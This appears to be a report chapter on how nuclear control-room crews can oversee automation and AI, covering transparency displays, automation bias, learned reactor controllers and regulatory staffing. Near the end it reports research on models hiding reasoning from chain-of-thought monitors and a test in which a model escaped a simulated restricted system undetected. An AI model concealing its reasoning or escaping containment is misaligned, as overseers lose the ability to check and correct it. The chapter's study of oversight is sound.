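*Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Britt, Skjerve and colleagues, 2002) describes two Halden experiments that are probably the ones already discussed. Licensed operators had to handle two kinds of automation malfunction. One interface gave them graphical and verbal feedback on the automation's activity, while the other left them to infer it. The first experiment found no clear effect on how well the operators and the automation performed together, though it showed that the display needed changes. The second found a clear effect. If these are the same experiments,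 the favourable result for the first came from a later analysis, which makes it less convincing. Both are still unusually relevant because the automation itself malfunctioned, which did not happen in Halden's 2002 test of automated procedures.

The third experiment was the 2009 test in which automation started up a simulated plant. The automated procedure's own displays presented it as a software agent with goals and a plan. Skraaning and Jamieson did not find the benefits they had found for single components.

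The displays were almost certainly the ones in a set of Jamieson's slides from a meeting in Oslo, which *Visualisering og grensesnitt* (Johnsen, 2011) collects. One display used circles to show the agent's status and planned activities, with details of the current step and its alarms. Another divided the plant's start-up into sectors, one for each part of the procedure. If the agent met a problem, it paused until the operator pressed "Continue".

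Operators liked the displays, which gave them a good overview and helped them predict what would happen next, and their trust in the automation rose. But according to the slides, overall task performance did not differ with and without the agent, and crews with the agent were worse at detecting problems. (The slides do not make clear whether the comparison crews lacked the agent itself or only its displays.) Operators also found the agent's strategy unclear when it paused, which was when they had to step in.

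Skraaning and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that too much information about automation can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. Where the information appears may also matter. An interlock's status can appear beside the pump it blocks, so an operator looking at the pump sees both. A separate agent display draws attention away from the plant and can show a plan going smoothly while a valve is leaking. Higher trust could then have given operators less reason to look beyond that display.

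The experiment cannot show which explanation is right. It also varied staffing, overview displays and scenario difficulty, and any of these could have hidden a benefit. Until someone separates these effects, designers have better evidence for adding information about automation to the plant displays operators already use than for building a separate screen about the agent.

### The best-known transparency model

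*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes the three levels of the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which came from a US military research laboratory. At the first level, the display shows the automation's goals and proposed actions. The second adds its reasoning, and the third adds the expected outcome and how uncertain it is. For example, a system that advises operators on leaks would propose isolating steam generator B at the first level. At the second, it would add that radiation is high in B's steam line, and at the third, that isolation should stop the release within a certain time.

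Skraaning and colleagues judged the evidence for the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model too inconsistent to validate it. Designers put different information at the same level, so a "level 2" display in one experiment might not match a "level 2" display in another. More transparency improved performance in some tests but not in others, and its effects on workload were mostly weak. Several experiments reported no measurements of situation awareness, and others found small effects on it or none.

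Van de Merwe and colleagues found 17 suitable experiments among 1,714 search results. About half were military and only one was nuclear. Transparency tended to improve awareness and performance without adding workload when people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised its work. This is encouraging for leak advisers, but the evidence comes mainly from people directing drones and military robots.

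### Can an explanation make wrong advice more convincing?

A later meta-analysis also found benefits from transparency, which greatly improved the accuracy of people working with automation, according to *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025). Transparency also made people depend on the automation more. This helps if they had been ignoring good advice, but it could also lead them to accept more bad advice.

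Transparency can reduce checking. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) reports an experiment in which people given more information about the automation verified its advice less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. The paper counts the reduced checking as a benefit because decisions took less time, but it would be a warning sign for a crew whose job is to catch rare errors. When the stakes were higher, participants checked more and were better at rejecting wrong advice.

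In a 2021 study, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of product reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test with advice from an AI system. Adding explanations to the advice made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong.

*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations also failed to protect clinicians from biased AI advice. Accurate advice raised their diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points. Advice from a deliberately biased system lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

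An explanation can be worthwhile even if it makes operators accept more wrong advice. Suppose a machine is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and an explanation makes operators 10 percentage points more likely to accept its advice, whether right or wrong. They then accept 95 more correct recommendations and five more wrong ones. The explanation does more good than harm if accepting a wrong recommendation is less than 19 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. That trade-off might be acceptable for adjusting a tank level, but not for stopping emergency injection.

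A display can expose a mistaken diagnosis only if it directs the operator to something that would look different if the diagnosis were wrong. For example, when a failed radiation monitor leads an automated adviser to misidentify the faulty steam generator, an accurate explanation of the adviser's reasoning will point the operator to that same monitor.

### Displays built on physical balances

Water that enters a steam generator has to leave as steam or stay there. A display can use this to reveal a leak that no single reading shows:

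leak into the generator = steam leaving + rise in stored water − feedwater entering

A display of the balance between feedwater and steam lets operators see both a leak into a steam generator and the automatic controller's response to it. For example, if 480 kilograms of steam leave the generator each second and 450 kilograms of feedwater enter it, while the water level holds steady, a broken tube is a likely source of the other 30 kilograms. An operator who watched only the level would see nothing unusual, because the controller has reduced the feedwater to compensate.

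Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested ecological interface design at Halden. This method builds displays around the physical relations that govern a system, so that operators can work out problems nobody planned for. Six licensed crews used a boiling water reactor simulator that matched their own plant. The researchers compared new displays, which showed mass and energy balances for the turbine side, with computer versions of the old wall panels and with an improved set that included small trend graphs.

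Each crew faced six faults, only three of which plant procedures could resolve. An expert scored the turbine operators against solutions prepared in advance, with separate scores for before and after the first alarm. The balance displays gave operators a marked advantage when they were watching for unanticipated events, but made no difference to the other tasks.

This result is valuable because it covers the period when the alarm system is silent and people are most prone to omission errors. But each crew apparently faced only one unfamiliar fault with each type of display, and the expert could presumably see which display was in use. Lau and colleagues had also expected the displays to help operators deal with unfamiliar faults after the alarm, but the displays did not help with this.

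A balance display needs reliable measurements of everything flowing in and out, because a single faulty flow meter can make it show a leak that doesn't exist. Operators can see from the display that the readings disagree, but not which one is wrong. They also have to learn to read it, although during an event it could save them from doing the subtraction in their heads.

### Raw readings, confidence and limits

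A simpler measure is to show the raw readings beside the machine's conclusion, so that operators don't have to search for them. This should help most when the readings are correct but the machine's conclusion is wrong. It helps less when a sensor is wrong, because operators then see the same false value that the machine used.

The evidence comes from outside control rooms and is mixed. The meta-analysis by Pharmer and colleagues found overall benefits from transparency, and it counted raw data as one form of transparency. In the nursing experiment described earlier, however, marking the relevant vital signs did not help people resist wrong predictions. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) found that extra information improved performance only when the display also recommended a decision. That result favours putting evidence next to advice, but people can still read the advice first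 and then look for evidence that fits it.

Each reading takes operators time to check, so a designer should choose a few readings that distinguish between the likely explanations, including some the automation did not use.

Showing the machine's confidence could help operators decide which conclusions to check. Suppose 50 of 1,000 diagnoses are wrong, and the machine marks 100 as uncertain. If those 100 include 40 of the wrong ones, a crew can catch up to 80 per cent of the errors by checking only those 100. If the machine's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, the 100 will include only about five errors.

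Pharmer and colleagues tested confidence ratings with students who steered a simulated ship away from collisions. An automated aid gave advice that was right seven times out of eight, and half of the participants also saw its confidence ratings. The ratings did not improve trust, use of the advice or safety.

Explaining the aid beforehand seemed to work better. Participants who learned which factors the aid considered, including the navigation rules they had just been taught, followed it more and kept ships further apart than people in a previous study. But the designers had also changed the aid to give weight to those rules, so people may have followed it more because its advice now agreed with what they knew, rather than because of the explanation.

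A confidence rating is least useful when a faulty instrument gives a clear but false signal, because the automation may give a wrong diagnosis a high rating. The display should therefore also show the limits of the diagnosis, such as "depends on one radiation monitor" or "not valid during shutdown". Skraaning's list of failures includes automation that works as intended, but in conditions it was not designed for and with operators who do not know its limits. Operators can read the limits on the display in a few seconds. Most of the work falls to the designers, who have to find out what the limits are.

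### Judging before seeing the answer

If operators form their own view before seeing the machine's answer, the answer cannot influence that view. This method also produces a record of disagreements, which the crew can investigate. No published experiment appears to have tested it directly in a nuclear control room.

Experiments outside nuclear control rooms suggest that asking people for their own decision before showing them the automation's advice makes them less likely to accept wrong advice, but also less likely to accept correct advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people think before accepting advice, including one that asked for their own decision first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, but the ones that reduced it most got the lowest ratings from users. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary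 radiologists to read X-rays with AI. Those who gave a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

Committing to an answer seems to make people attached to it. A control room could reduce this problem by having operators check a third source of evidence when their answer differs from the machine's, instead of automatically accepting either one.

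Making a judgment before seeing the automation's answer takes as long as an independent diagnosis, so a crew cannot do it for 20 recommendations an hour. It makes most sense for decisions that are hard to reverse or that remove protection, such as stopping an injection pump. For these, the display can hide the automation's answer until the operator has entered their own. If there is too little time for that, a second operator who has not seen the answer can take the key readings.

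### Practising by hand and training on failures

Periodic manual operation maintains the skills that Bainbridge expected to fade without practice. It may also restore attention. In 1996 Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues published a flight simulation study in which people using an automated engine monitor took over the monitoring for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they detected significantly more of its failures.

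The participants were not nuclear operators, and the experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts. In a plant, manual control can cause new errors, so operators have to practise rare adjustments on a simulator, though they can practise routine ones on the real equipment. An operator who adjusts feedwater by hand for part of a shift has less time for other work, and a supervisor may need to watch more closely.

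Training on failures gives operators experience of the automation being wrong, which they might otherwise never get in years of work. In 2008 Elin Bahner and two colleagues tested this with 24 people who used a diagnostic aid in a simulated process plant. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly. Stein reports that in aviation, too, exposing people to failures works better than only warning them, though it does not eliminate automation bias.

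Nuclear crews already train for failures of pumps, valves and instruments. They would also need scenarios in which the automation gives a plausible but wrong answer, or masks a plant fault while carrying out its own task. Skraaning's 2024 plans at Halden included experiments in which individual operators would face such automation failures on a simulator of a small modular reactor, followed by tests of measures that might help them.

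Failure training adds no work during a real event, but it takes simulator time from other scenarios. It could also teach operators to distrust the adviser too much, for example if the adviser is wrong in half of the training sessions but only once in 1,000 real uses. Instructors can reduce this risk by including many sessions in which the advice is right and by telling operators how often the adviser has failed.

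### Giving one person the job of disagreeing

A crew could also appoint someone to look for evidence against the machine's conclusion. This gives that person permission to disagree and a reason to search. It would differ from simply adding another person, which did not help in Skitka's experiment.

Research outside the nuclear industry suggests that assigning someone to disagree only partly substitutes for real disagreement. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups produced more and better solutions when one member sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. A challenger may be more likely to disagree sincerely after taking different readings than after looking at the same screen.

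Personal responsibility may also help. Stein describes experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer omission and commission errors, while following procedures alone did not give the same protection. This suggests naming the person who will check a given decision and recording what they find.

Control room tests offer some indirect support for making checks part of the job. In trials of a computerised procedure that used green ticks to mark steps as satisfied, unlicensed operators at a training centre missed incorrect ticks. A crew at a plant's training simulator did not have this problem, because their normal working rules required them to check everything. But confirming each step added to the shift supervisor's workload. The shift technical advisor could act as challenger without taking an operator away from the controls, if the advisor reaches the room in time.

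### A screen for refuting a leak diagnosis

Some of these measures could work together in the case of the adviser that wrongly attributes a broken tube in generator A to generator B. Suppose the reactor has tripped, and auxiliary feedwater is flowing to all four generators. The monitor on B's steam line has failed and reads high. The system will isolate B in two minutes unless the crew objects.

| Part of the screen | What it shows |
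|---|---|
| Proposal | Tube leak in B; isolation starts in 2 minutes |
| Evidence used | High radiation in B's steam line, from one monitor |
| Prediction | With equal feedwater, B's level should rise faster than the others |
| Readings to check | Water level and feedwater flow for each generator, from separate instruments |
| Main alternative | Leak in another generator and a failed monitor on B |
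| Limits | The system cannot tell whether the monitor has failed |
| Response | "Hold" and "Approve" buttons of equal size |

The prediction is the most useful line because it shows the crew what would prove the diagnosis wrong. The flow readings matter because a healthy steam generator could also fill faster if it received more feedwater.

Allow 15 seconds to read the proposal, 12 seconds for each of the eight readings, 20 seconds to compare them and five to respond. One operator would take 136 seconds and miss the deadline. Two can divide the work. The turbine operator reads the four levels, without seeing the proposal, and says which generator is filling fastest. Meanwhile, the reactor operator reads the proposal and the four flows. Together they need

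15 + (4 × 12) + 20 + 5 = 88 seconds.

If each reading takes three seconds longer, the check takes 100 seconds, which leaves enough time to repeat one reading. But if another task takes half of the reactor operator's attention, the flow readings take twice as long and the check again takes 136 seconds. The designers would then have to bring the readings closer together, leave out the less important ones or give the crew more time.

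In this case the turbine operator says "A", the flows are equal, and B's level is rising no faster than the levels in the other healthy generators. The prediction has failed, so the reactor operator presses "Hold". The crew does not have to prove first that A is leaking, which matters because people in the emissions experiment let more errors through when they had to supply a correction for each one. Pressing "Hold" should stop the countdown, leave feedwater running and return the crew to the normal procedure for finding the damaged generator.

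A small leak might not make the generators' levels diverge within two minutes. The crew should press "Hold" in that case too, because the monitor is the only evidence for isolating B, and a small leak fills a generator slowly enough that the crew can take more time.

The layout is only a proposal, and the 12-second readings come from one simulated display. A simulator trial would need to give crews both correct and wrong diagnoses and count how often they held each kind. If the screen led crews to hold every recommendation, they would catch all the wrong ones but also delay isolating generators that really were leaking.

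## What changes when the automation learns from data or writes in language?

One line of the proposed leak screen tells operators what the system cannot detect. Designers can find these limits in fixed logic by reading it, but with AI they have to find them by testing and will probably miss some. Language models can also phrase a wrong diagnosis as fluently as a right one, which makes the error harder to notice.

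A common response is to let AI act only within limits that conventional equipment enforces. This can protect the reactor core well, but operators still have to catch errors that stay within the limits, including many wrong diagnoses.

### Checking a system that has no full specification

Engineers can check a protection system against an exact rule, such as the two-out-of-four vote on low pressuriser pressure. Each channel is either past its limit or not, so there are only 16 combinations and engineers can test them all.

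A neural network, the most common type of learning system today, has no comparable rule. It contains anywhere from thousands to many billions of numbers, which training adjusts until the network's answers match a set of examples. Those numbers determine what the network does, but engineers cannot tell from reading them how it would respond to an unfamiliar accident. They have to test it on more examples and judge from the results.

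This makes a very low error rate hard to demonstrate. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) contrasts an AI system that is right 94 per cent of the time with nuclear control, which needs failure rates of around one in a million. The AI system would make 60,000 errors in a million uses. Engineers would need about three million tests without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in a million uses, by the same arithmetic that gave 300 crews for ruling out a 1 per cent miss rate. The tests would also have to resemble the situations the system will meet, and nobody can be sure that they do for rare accidents.

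Even a perfect test score can mislead. *AutoGraph* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that identified the initial fault with 100 per cent accuracy in data from seven simulated scenarios. A network trained to choose among seven answers will normally give one of them even for an event it wasn't trained on, unless its designers add a way to reject unfamiliar data. Because the data came from a simulator, the score is also weak evidence of how the network would perform in a real plant, where sensors drift.

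Bye warns against treating all AI alike. Engineers can test many learned systems much like ordinary software, because the same input gives the same output. This helps them reproduce errors, though a repeatable answer can still be wrong. A language model builds its answer word by word from patterns in its training text, and it can invent facts, which researchers call hallucination. It might write that radiation is high in generator B's steam line when the monitor has failed or the model has received no reading. A colleague who was guessing might hesitate, but the model's sentence would look the same whether or not it had a valid reading.

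### A learned controller at a research reactor

In July 2026 researchers used AI to adjust the power of PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University. The reactor dates from 1962 and has run on digital controls since 2019. In 2025 it was the only facility with an NRC licence for a fully digital safety and control system, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Purdue's research reactor aids in advanced reactor development* (2025).

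The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually chooses high-scoring actions more often. A designer might deduct points whenever reactor power misses its target, and more points for each unnecessary rod movement. The program is usually trained in a simulation because its early attempts are poor. In *Demonstrating Autonomous Control*, Chatzidakis (2025) planned to train AI on physics models and operating data from PUR-1. His slides show the AI moving an auxiliary rod that is separate from the reactor's control rods.

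Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes a test in which the team first adjusted the reactor's power remotely with a conventional control loop, then added a reinforcement learning model. Computers in Idaho, linked to the reactor through a cloud system in Virginia, calculated how the auxiliary rod should move. The system smoothed out small power fluctuations without anyone on site moving a rod by hand. The reactor's own safety systems kept full control throughout.

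The demonstration shows that a learned controller can adjust a real reactor over a long-distance link while separate equipment protects it. The laboratory announced no comparison with the conventional loop, so the demonstration is not evidence that AI controlled the power better. The task also involved steady operation, so it did not test accident diagnosis.

A simulation offers better evidence on performance. *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared learned controllers with a standard PID controller, which responds to the size, duration and rate of change of an error. It reports that the learned controllers kept errors lower and used less control effort when random noise was added to the power measurements. Random noise averages out over time, however, whereas a sensor that always reads 5 per cent low would mislead both kinds of controller.

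Idaho National Laboratory also leads PROMETHEUS, a much larger project to use AI in designing, licensing, building and operating reactors. In January 2026 the laboratory's director, John Wagner, told Congress that the project would demonstrate a reactor operated by AI "with minimal human intervention", according to the trade magazine POWER. The laboratory planned to check its computer models against data from a 300-kilowatt research reactor and from MARVEL, a microreactor due to connect to a local grid by late 2027 or early 2028.

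In July the US Department of Energy selected PROMETHEUS, a development programme, for $60 million over three years, but it still had to negotiate terms before paying. World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* (2026) lists 32 partners and describes plans to operate reactors "with human-in-the-loop workflows". That phrase could describe a person who approves every rod movement or one who watches ten reactors and rarely intervenes. The programme does not yet have an AI-run reactor for a crew to oversee.

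The laboratory's scientists already use AI for paperwork. One of them, Jackson Harter, said in Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) that it gets him 70 to 90 per cent of the way, and that an expert has to examine the result. A control room crew may have two minutes to check and complete an AI's work, while he can spend an afternoon on it.

### Giving a language model a narrow job

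Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois have tried to prevent a language model from hallucinating by leaving the diagnosis to other software. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes their system. A program called PRO-AID compares plant readings with a physics-based model of normal behaviour and calculates which faults could explain any mismatch. A symbolic engine, which works with explicit rules, puts this reasoning into a structured form and restricts what the language model can write. The language model then explains the fault and answers operators' questions.

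In a simplified example of such a diagnosis, two flow meters on one pipe disagree. The upstream meter reads 50 kilograms a second and the downstream one reads 40. The tank at the end of the pipe is gaining 40 kilograms a second, so the downstream meter is probably right. If the pump's speed and pressure also imply a flow of 40, the upstream meter is probably faulty. If they imply 50, water is probably leaking out between the meters. An operator can repeat each comparison without trusting the language model.

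The engineers tried the system on a facility that tests components for sodium-cooled reactors. The system diagnosed a faulty sensor and explained the problem to the operators. The engineers took this as evidence that the system can be trusted in complex plants, but one correct diagnosis is far from enough to establish an error rate.

Restricting the language model also cannot correct a mistake that PRO-AID has made. And a fluent explanation may leave out uncertainty. If PRO-AID puts the chance of a faulty meter at 60 per cent and a leak at 40 per cent, the sentence "the upstream meter has failed" gives operators little reason to look for a leak.

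### Software that works through the control screens

AutoGraph, from Tsinghua University in Beijing, clicks through control room screens to find a reading. It uses a map that shows where items appear on a simulator's screens and the routes between them. For each procedure step, the software finds the item on the map and makes the necessary clicks. Its developers built the map by hand, so this part of the system behaves more like a fixed program than a learned one.

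Xiao and colleagues tested the AutoGraph software on a full-scope simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor. They compared it with six graduate students and offered the fastest student a reward. All 29 steps were look-ups, such as checking whether a pressure was 13.86 megapascals. AutoGraph was faster throughout.

Software that looks up values could increase a crew's capacity for verification by saving time on navigation, provided the operator still reads the value. If the software also compares the value with the procedure, it has taken over the check, and someone needs another way to verify it. The look-ups also provide little evidence about whether such software could safely operate a valve, because a wrong click on a control could stop a pump rather than just waste a few seconds.

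The same group built AutoGraph into a larger system that estimates how likely the operator is to make a mistake. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, describe how it would handle an event:

1. A neural network identifies the event from plant data.
2. AutoGraph turns the relevant procedure into a path through the screens.
3. A computer model of human thought simulates the operator's work and estimates the time needed.
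4. A language model helps to estimate the chance of error from conditions such as stress and task complexity.
5. A "safety gate" combines the estimates and decides how much the system may do.

When the estimated risk is low, the system may help with minor screen navigation. When the risk is high, the system can only suggest an action, explain the risk and wait for the operator's approval.

The time estimate has a large effect on the result. NuHF-Claw assumes that the time people need follows a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail of slow responses. If *M* is the median time needed and *A* the time available, the chance of running out of time is

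*P* = 1 − Φ(ln(*A*/*M*)/0.28)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution. With 15 minutes available and a median of 10, *P* is about 7 per cent. If the median is really 12 minutes, *P* is about 21 per cent. A two-minute error in the simulated operator could therefore move the estimate across a 10 per cent threshold and change what the gate allows.

Another problem with the gate's design is that it requests an operator's approval when it estimates that the operator is overloaded or likely to err, which is when that approval is least reliable. NuHF-Claw already estimates the workload of several operators. In one test, it rated the first reactor operator's workload at 56 and the other two operators' at 33 and 37. Using these estimates to send the decision to a less busy operator would be better.

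Estimating the chance of error can take up to 150 seconds, longer than the two minutes the leak screen allows the crew. Xiao and colleagues list reducing such delays as future work.

In the test, three graduate students carried out shutdown procedures on a simulator, although the paper's discussion refers to six participants. The reported results cover workload, screen paths and completion times, but not how often the gate stopped a wrong recommendation, which is the result that matters most for oversight.

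The AutoGraph experiment also gives some reason to doubt the error estimates. The students made two errors on one look-up step, where a method closely related to NuHF-Claw's put the chance of error at 0.82 per cent. At that rate, if each of the six students tried the step once, two or more errors would occur in only about 1 in 1,000 experiments. The researchers chose the step because of the errors, but even across all 29 steps, the chance of two or more errors on any one step is about 3 per cent. Racing for a reward probably made the students more careless than the method assumed.

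### Does AI support improve operators' performance?

A study in a simulated chemical control room gives the clearest comparison. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, asked 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to run a formaldehyde plant in which equipment failed. They divided the participants into four groups of 23 and analysed results from 87:

| Group | Prioritised alarms | Procedures on screen | AI support |
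|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The AI support detected faults early, described their likely consequences and gave a shortened list of recovery steps suited to the situation. The difference between groups 3 and 4 therefore measures what it added.

In the two easier scenarios, which involved the nitrogen supply to a tank, people with AI support reacted and recovered faster and faced fewer alarms. In the hardest scenario, where cooling failed and alarms flooded the screen, the only significant difference was that people with AI support acknowledged more alarms.

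AI support did not significantly change the error rate in any scenario. Prioritising the alarms, a much simpler change, significantly reduced errors in the hardest scenario, but that was one of 31 comparisons between groups 1 and 2, so it could be due to chance. With just over 20 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit from AI. As in the Halden test of automated procedures, no scenario was designed to make the support fail, so the study provides little evidence of how well people catch wrong advice.

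Research on trust has a similar gap. In *Trustworthiness and Trust*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) reviewed 41 papers for Idaho National Laboratory on what might affect operators' trust in language models. Twenty-one of the papers dealt with the system's trustworthiness, nine with its performance, six with perceived risk and five with the operator's skill. The review found that nobody had yet studied how the particular risks of nuclear operation affect trust in language models.

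Results from other fields do not fill this gap. In some settings people relied more on automation when the risk was high, and in others they used it less. A meta-analysis that Yamani and colleagues cite found that trust in AI also depends on its apparent personality and reputation, which may have little to do with whether its diagnosis is right. It found that people with more experience of AI trusted it more, so experience could increase reliance as well as skill.

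Yamani and colleagues suggest having language models compare their answers with plant records. This could reduce invented answers, but they warn that too much retrieved material can make the important part hard to find. An old maintenance record also can't show whether a valve is open now.

### Keeping AI within limits that other equipment enforces

Bye proposes that designers limit the AI to a few defined inputs and outputs, test it for that use and rely on separate safety systems if it fails. The safety claim can then depend on conventional equipment, even if nobody can prove that the AI is safe. PUR-1 used a version of this arrangement.

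The quality of the AI still matters, because every serious mistake tests the protection. If the controller causes *f* dangerous situations a year, and the protection fails to stop a fraction *q* of them, the expected number of unprotected events each year is

*f* × *q*

Under the invented sensor failure rates used earlier, two-out-of-four voting misses about 4 in every million events. A controller that makes one dangerous mistake a year would cause 0.000004 unprotected events a year, and one that makes 100 such mistakes a year would cause 0.0004.

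Shared equipment could matter much more. If 1 in 1,000 of the controller's dangerous mistakes comes from a sensor fault that also disables the protection, *q* is at least 0.001, about 250 times higher. The controller and the protection system therefore need separate sensors.

Physics can also enforce a limit, for example if the AI controls only a weak rod. Nuclear engineers describe a rod's strength by how much reactivity it can add, meaning how far it can push the chain reaction away from a steady state. Most neutrons appear immediately after fission, but a small fraction, *β*, arrive seconds later and make the reactor slow enough to control. If withdrawing the rod adds reactivity *ρ*, and *ρ* is smaller than *β*, power quickly rises by a factor of roughly

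*β*/(*β* − *ρ*)

The power then grows by a factor of 2.7 about every (*β* − *ρ*)/(0.08*ρ*) seconds, if rising temperature does not slow it. For a rod worth a tenth of *β*, the power initially rises by 11 per cent, then takes nearly two minutes to grow by each further factor of 2.7. If the AI completely withdrew this rod at half power, the reactor would take about 75 seconds to reach a trip limit of 109 per cent. A rod worth nine-tenths of *β* would raise the power almost tenfold at once. These values are illustrative, not those of PUR-1's rod.

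### Which harms lie inside the limits?

An AI controller can use up a safety margin without crossing a limit. Suppose a safety system acts when the water level in a tank falls to 20 per cent. A controller can hold the level at 22 per cent or at 50 and be within the limits. If the supply fails and the level drops by one percentage point a minute, the crew has two minutes before the safety system acts if the level started at 22 per cent, and 30 minutes if it started at 50.

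| What the AI does | Why the limits allow it | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Holds a tank nearly at its lower limit | The level is still acceptable | Time until the safety system would act if the supply failed |
| Compensates for a small leak | The level stays steady | Whether the water entering matches the water leaving |
| Recommends isolating the healthy steam generator | Operators may isolate any generator | Water levels in all the generators |
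| Filters out an important alarm | No protection limit has been reached | The complete alarm list |
| Moves a valve constantly | Each movement is small | Number of movements and signs of wear |

Tighter limits would prevent some of these harms. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described a general method in which a complex controller runs a process until simple logic switches control to a simpler, well-tested controller. The switch has to leave the simpler controller enough time to act. For example, if a backup pump takes ten minutes to start, the logic should switch control away from the AI before the tank falls below 30 per cent, so that the pump is running before the level gets too low.

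This also makes the operator's job easier. The crew can check that the level is above 30 per cent, the handover logic is working and the backup pump is available, instead of judging whether the AI's last adjustment was the best one. All three conditions have clear specifications, and the checks resemble those crews already make in procedure E-0.

Fixed limits on commands offer much less protection against a wrong diagnosis. A valve command can be safe in one accident and harmful in another, so fixed logic would have to identify the accident before it could block the wrong command. If engineers could write logic that identified accidents reliably, they would have little need for AI to make the diagnosis. Before acting on a recommendation such as isolating a steam generator, the operator still needs separate evidence and enough time to use it.

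Confinement can also fail through links that designers overlook. Bye points out that an AI assistant that searches reports of past events becomes part of the control system if operators act on its answers during an event. AI can also cause a fault long before anyone needs the equipment, for example through a wrong assumption in a design or maintenance plan. The faulty part then stays within its limits until an accident tests it.

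Bye suggests keeping operators alert by giving them a random mixture of good and bad advice, though he admits the idea may be too wild. Airport security uses a version of this, in which X-ray machines sometimes add images of fictional weapons to scans of real bags. A test like this would be safest in a simulator. In a working plant, the system would have to withdraw the false advice before anyone acted on it, and the extra checking would take time from real work.

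### Can operators rely on the model's stated reasons?

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why this text can be informative. A standard language model processes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers, and it can carry results from later layers back to earlier ones only by writing them down. The written steps therefore serve as working memory. If a problem is hard enough, the model has to write out some of its reasoning in text that people can read.

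That threshold has risen sharply. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published tests of how hard a problem models can solve without writing out their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The best previously tested model had managed problems of about six minutes.

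Hard enough problems may still require written steps, so the result does not refute the argument about working memory. But many control room diagnoses may no longer be hard enough to require them. Two operators could compare the steam generators on the leak screen in about a minute and a half. The comparison is rough, because solving mathematics problems is different from diagnosing a plant, but it suggests that a model could reach such a diagnosis without showing how.

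Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

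An operator should therefore treat a stated reason as a claim about the plant. If the model writes that B's water level is rising fastest, the operator can look at the levels. But the claim may be true even if the model based its diagnosis on a broken radiation monitor and added the water level afterwards. Checking only the stated reasons would not reveal that the diagnosis relied on the broken monitor.

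Conventional software could help by recording which readings the model received and rerunning the diagnosis with one reading removed each time. If removing B's radiation reading changes the answer from B to A, the crew knows the diagnosis depends on that monitor, whatever the model wrote. With 20 readings this takes 20 extra runs, so the model has to be fast. The test can also miss a problem if two faulty readings support the same wrong answer, because removing either one leaves the other in place.

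A second AI system could also check the first. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers commonly use one advanced model to review another's actions and written reasoning. In a plant, both models might rely on the same sensors and share blind spots from similar training, so their agreement could be weak evidence that they are right.

AISI also tested a monitor with access only to a model's actions while the model tried to escape from a simulated restricted computer system. In the weakest version of that system, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The Mythos model was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and it refused to take part in 64 per cent of all runs. The monitor detected nearly all the escapes that required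 the most complicated actions.

A controller that can only set the position of one rod has far fewer ways to bypass its limits than an agent that can click anywhere on a control screen. Designers who use such an agent can make it send every command through conventional equipment that accepts only a short, fixed list of commands.

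## What do regulators require, and when may a plant do without the human check?

Conventional equipment can limit what an AI does, but American plants must also have licensed people who watch the reactor and can shut it down. Since April 2026, a new US rule has let designers do without much of this human oversight if they can show that the plant will stay safe in an accident without human action. Engineers, maintenance staff and regulators must then check in advance much of what a crew now checks during an accident.

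### Licensed people and manual switches

Part 50 of the NRC's regulations covers today's US fleet. Only licensed operators, or trainees under their direction, may work the controls that directly change a reactor's power. Others may use equipment that could affect the power only with the knowledge and consent of the operator at the controls. For example, an engineer who wants to increase the feedwater flow has to ask the operator first, because extra feedwater cools the reactor and can raise its power.

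The minimum crew depends on how many reactors and control rooms a station has. Two reactors that share a control room need five licensed operators, only one more than a single reactor needs. The NRC's staffing table has no entry for three or more reactors in one control room, so a designer who wants that arrangement has to justify the crew size with evidence.

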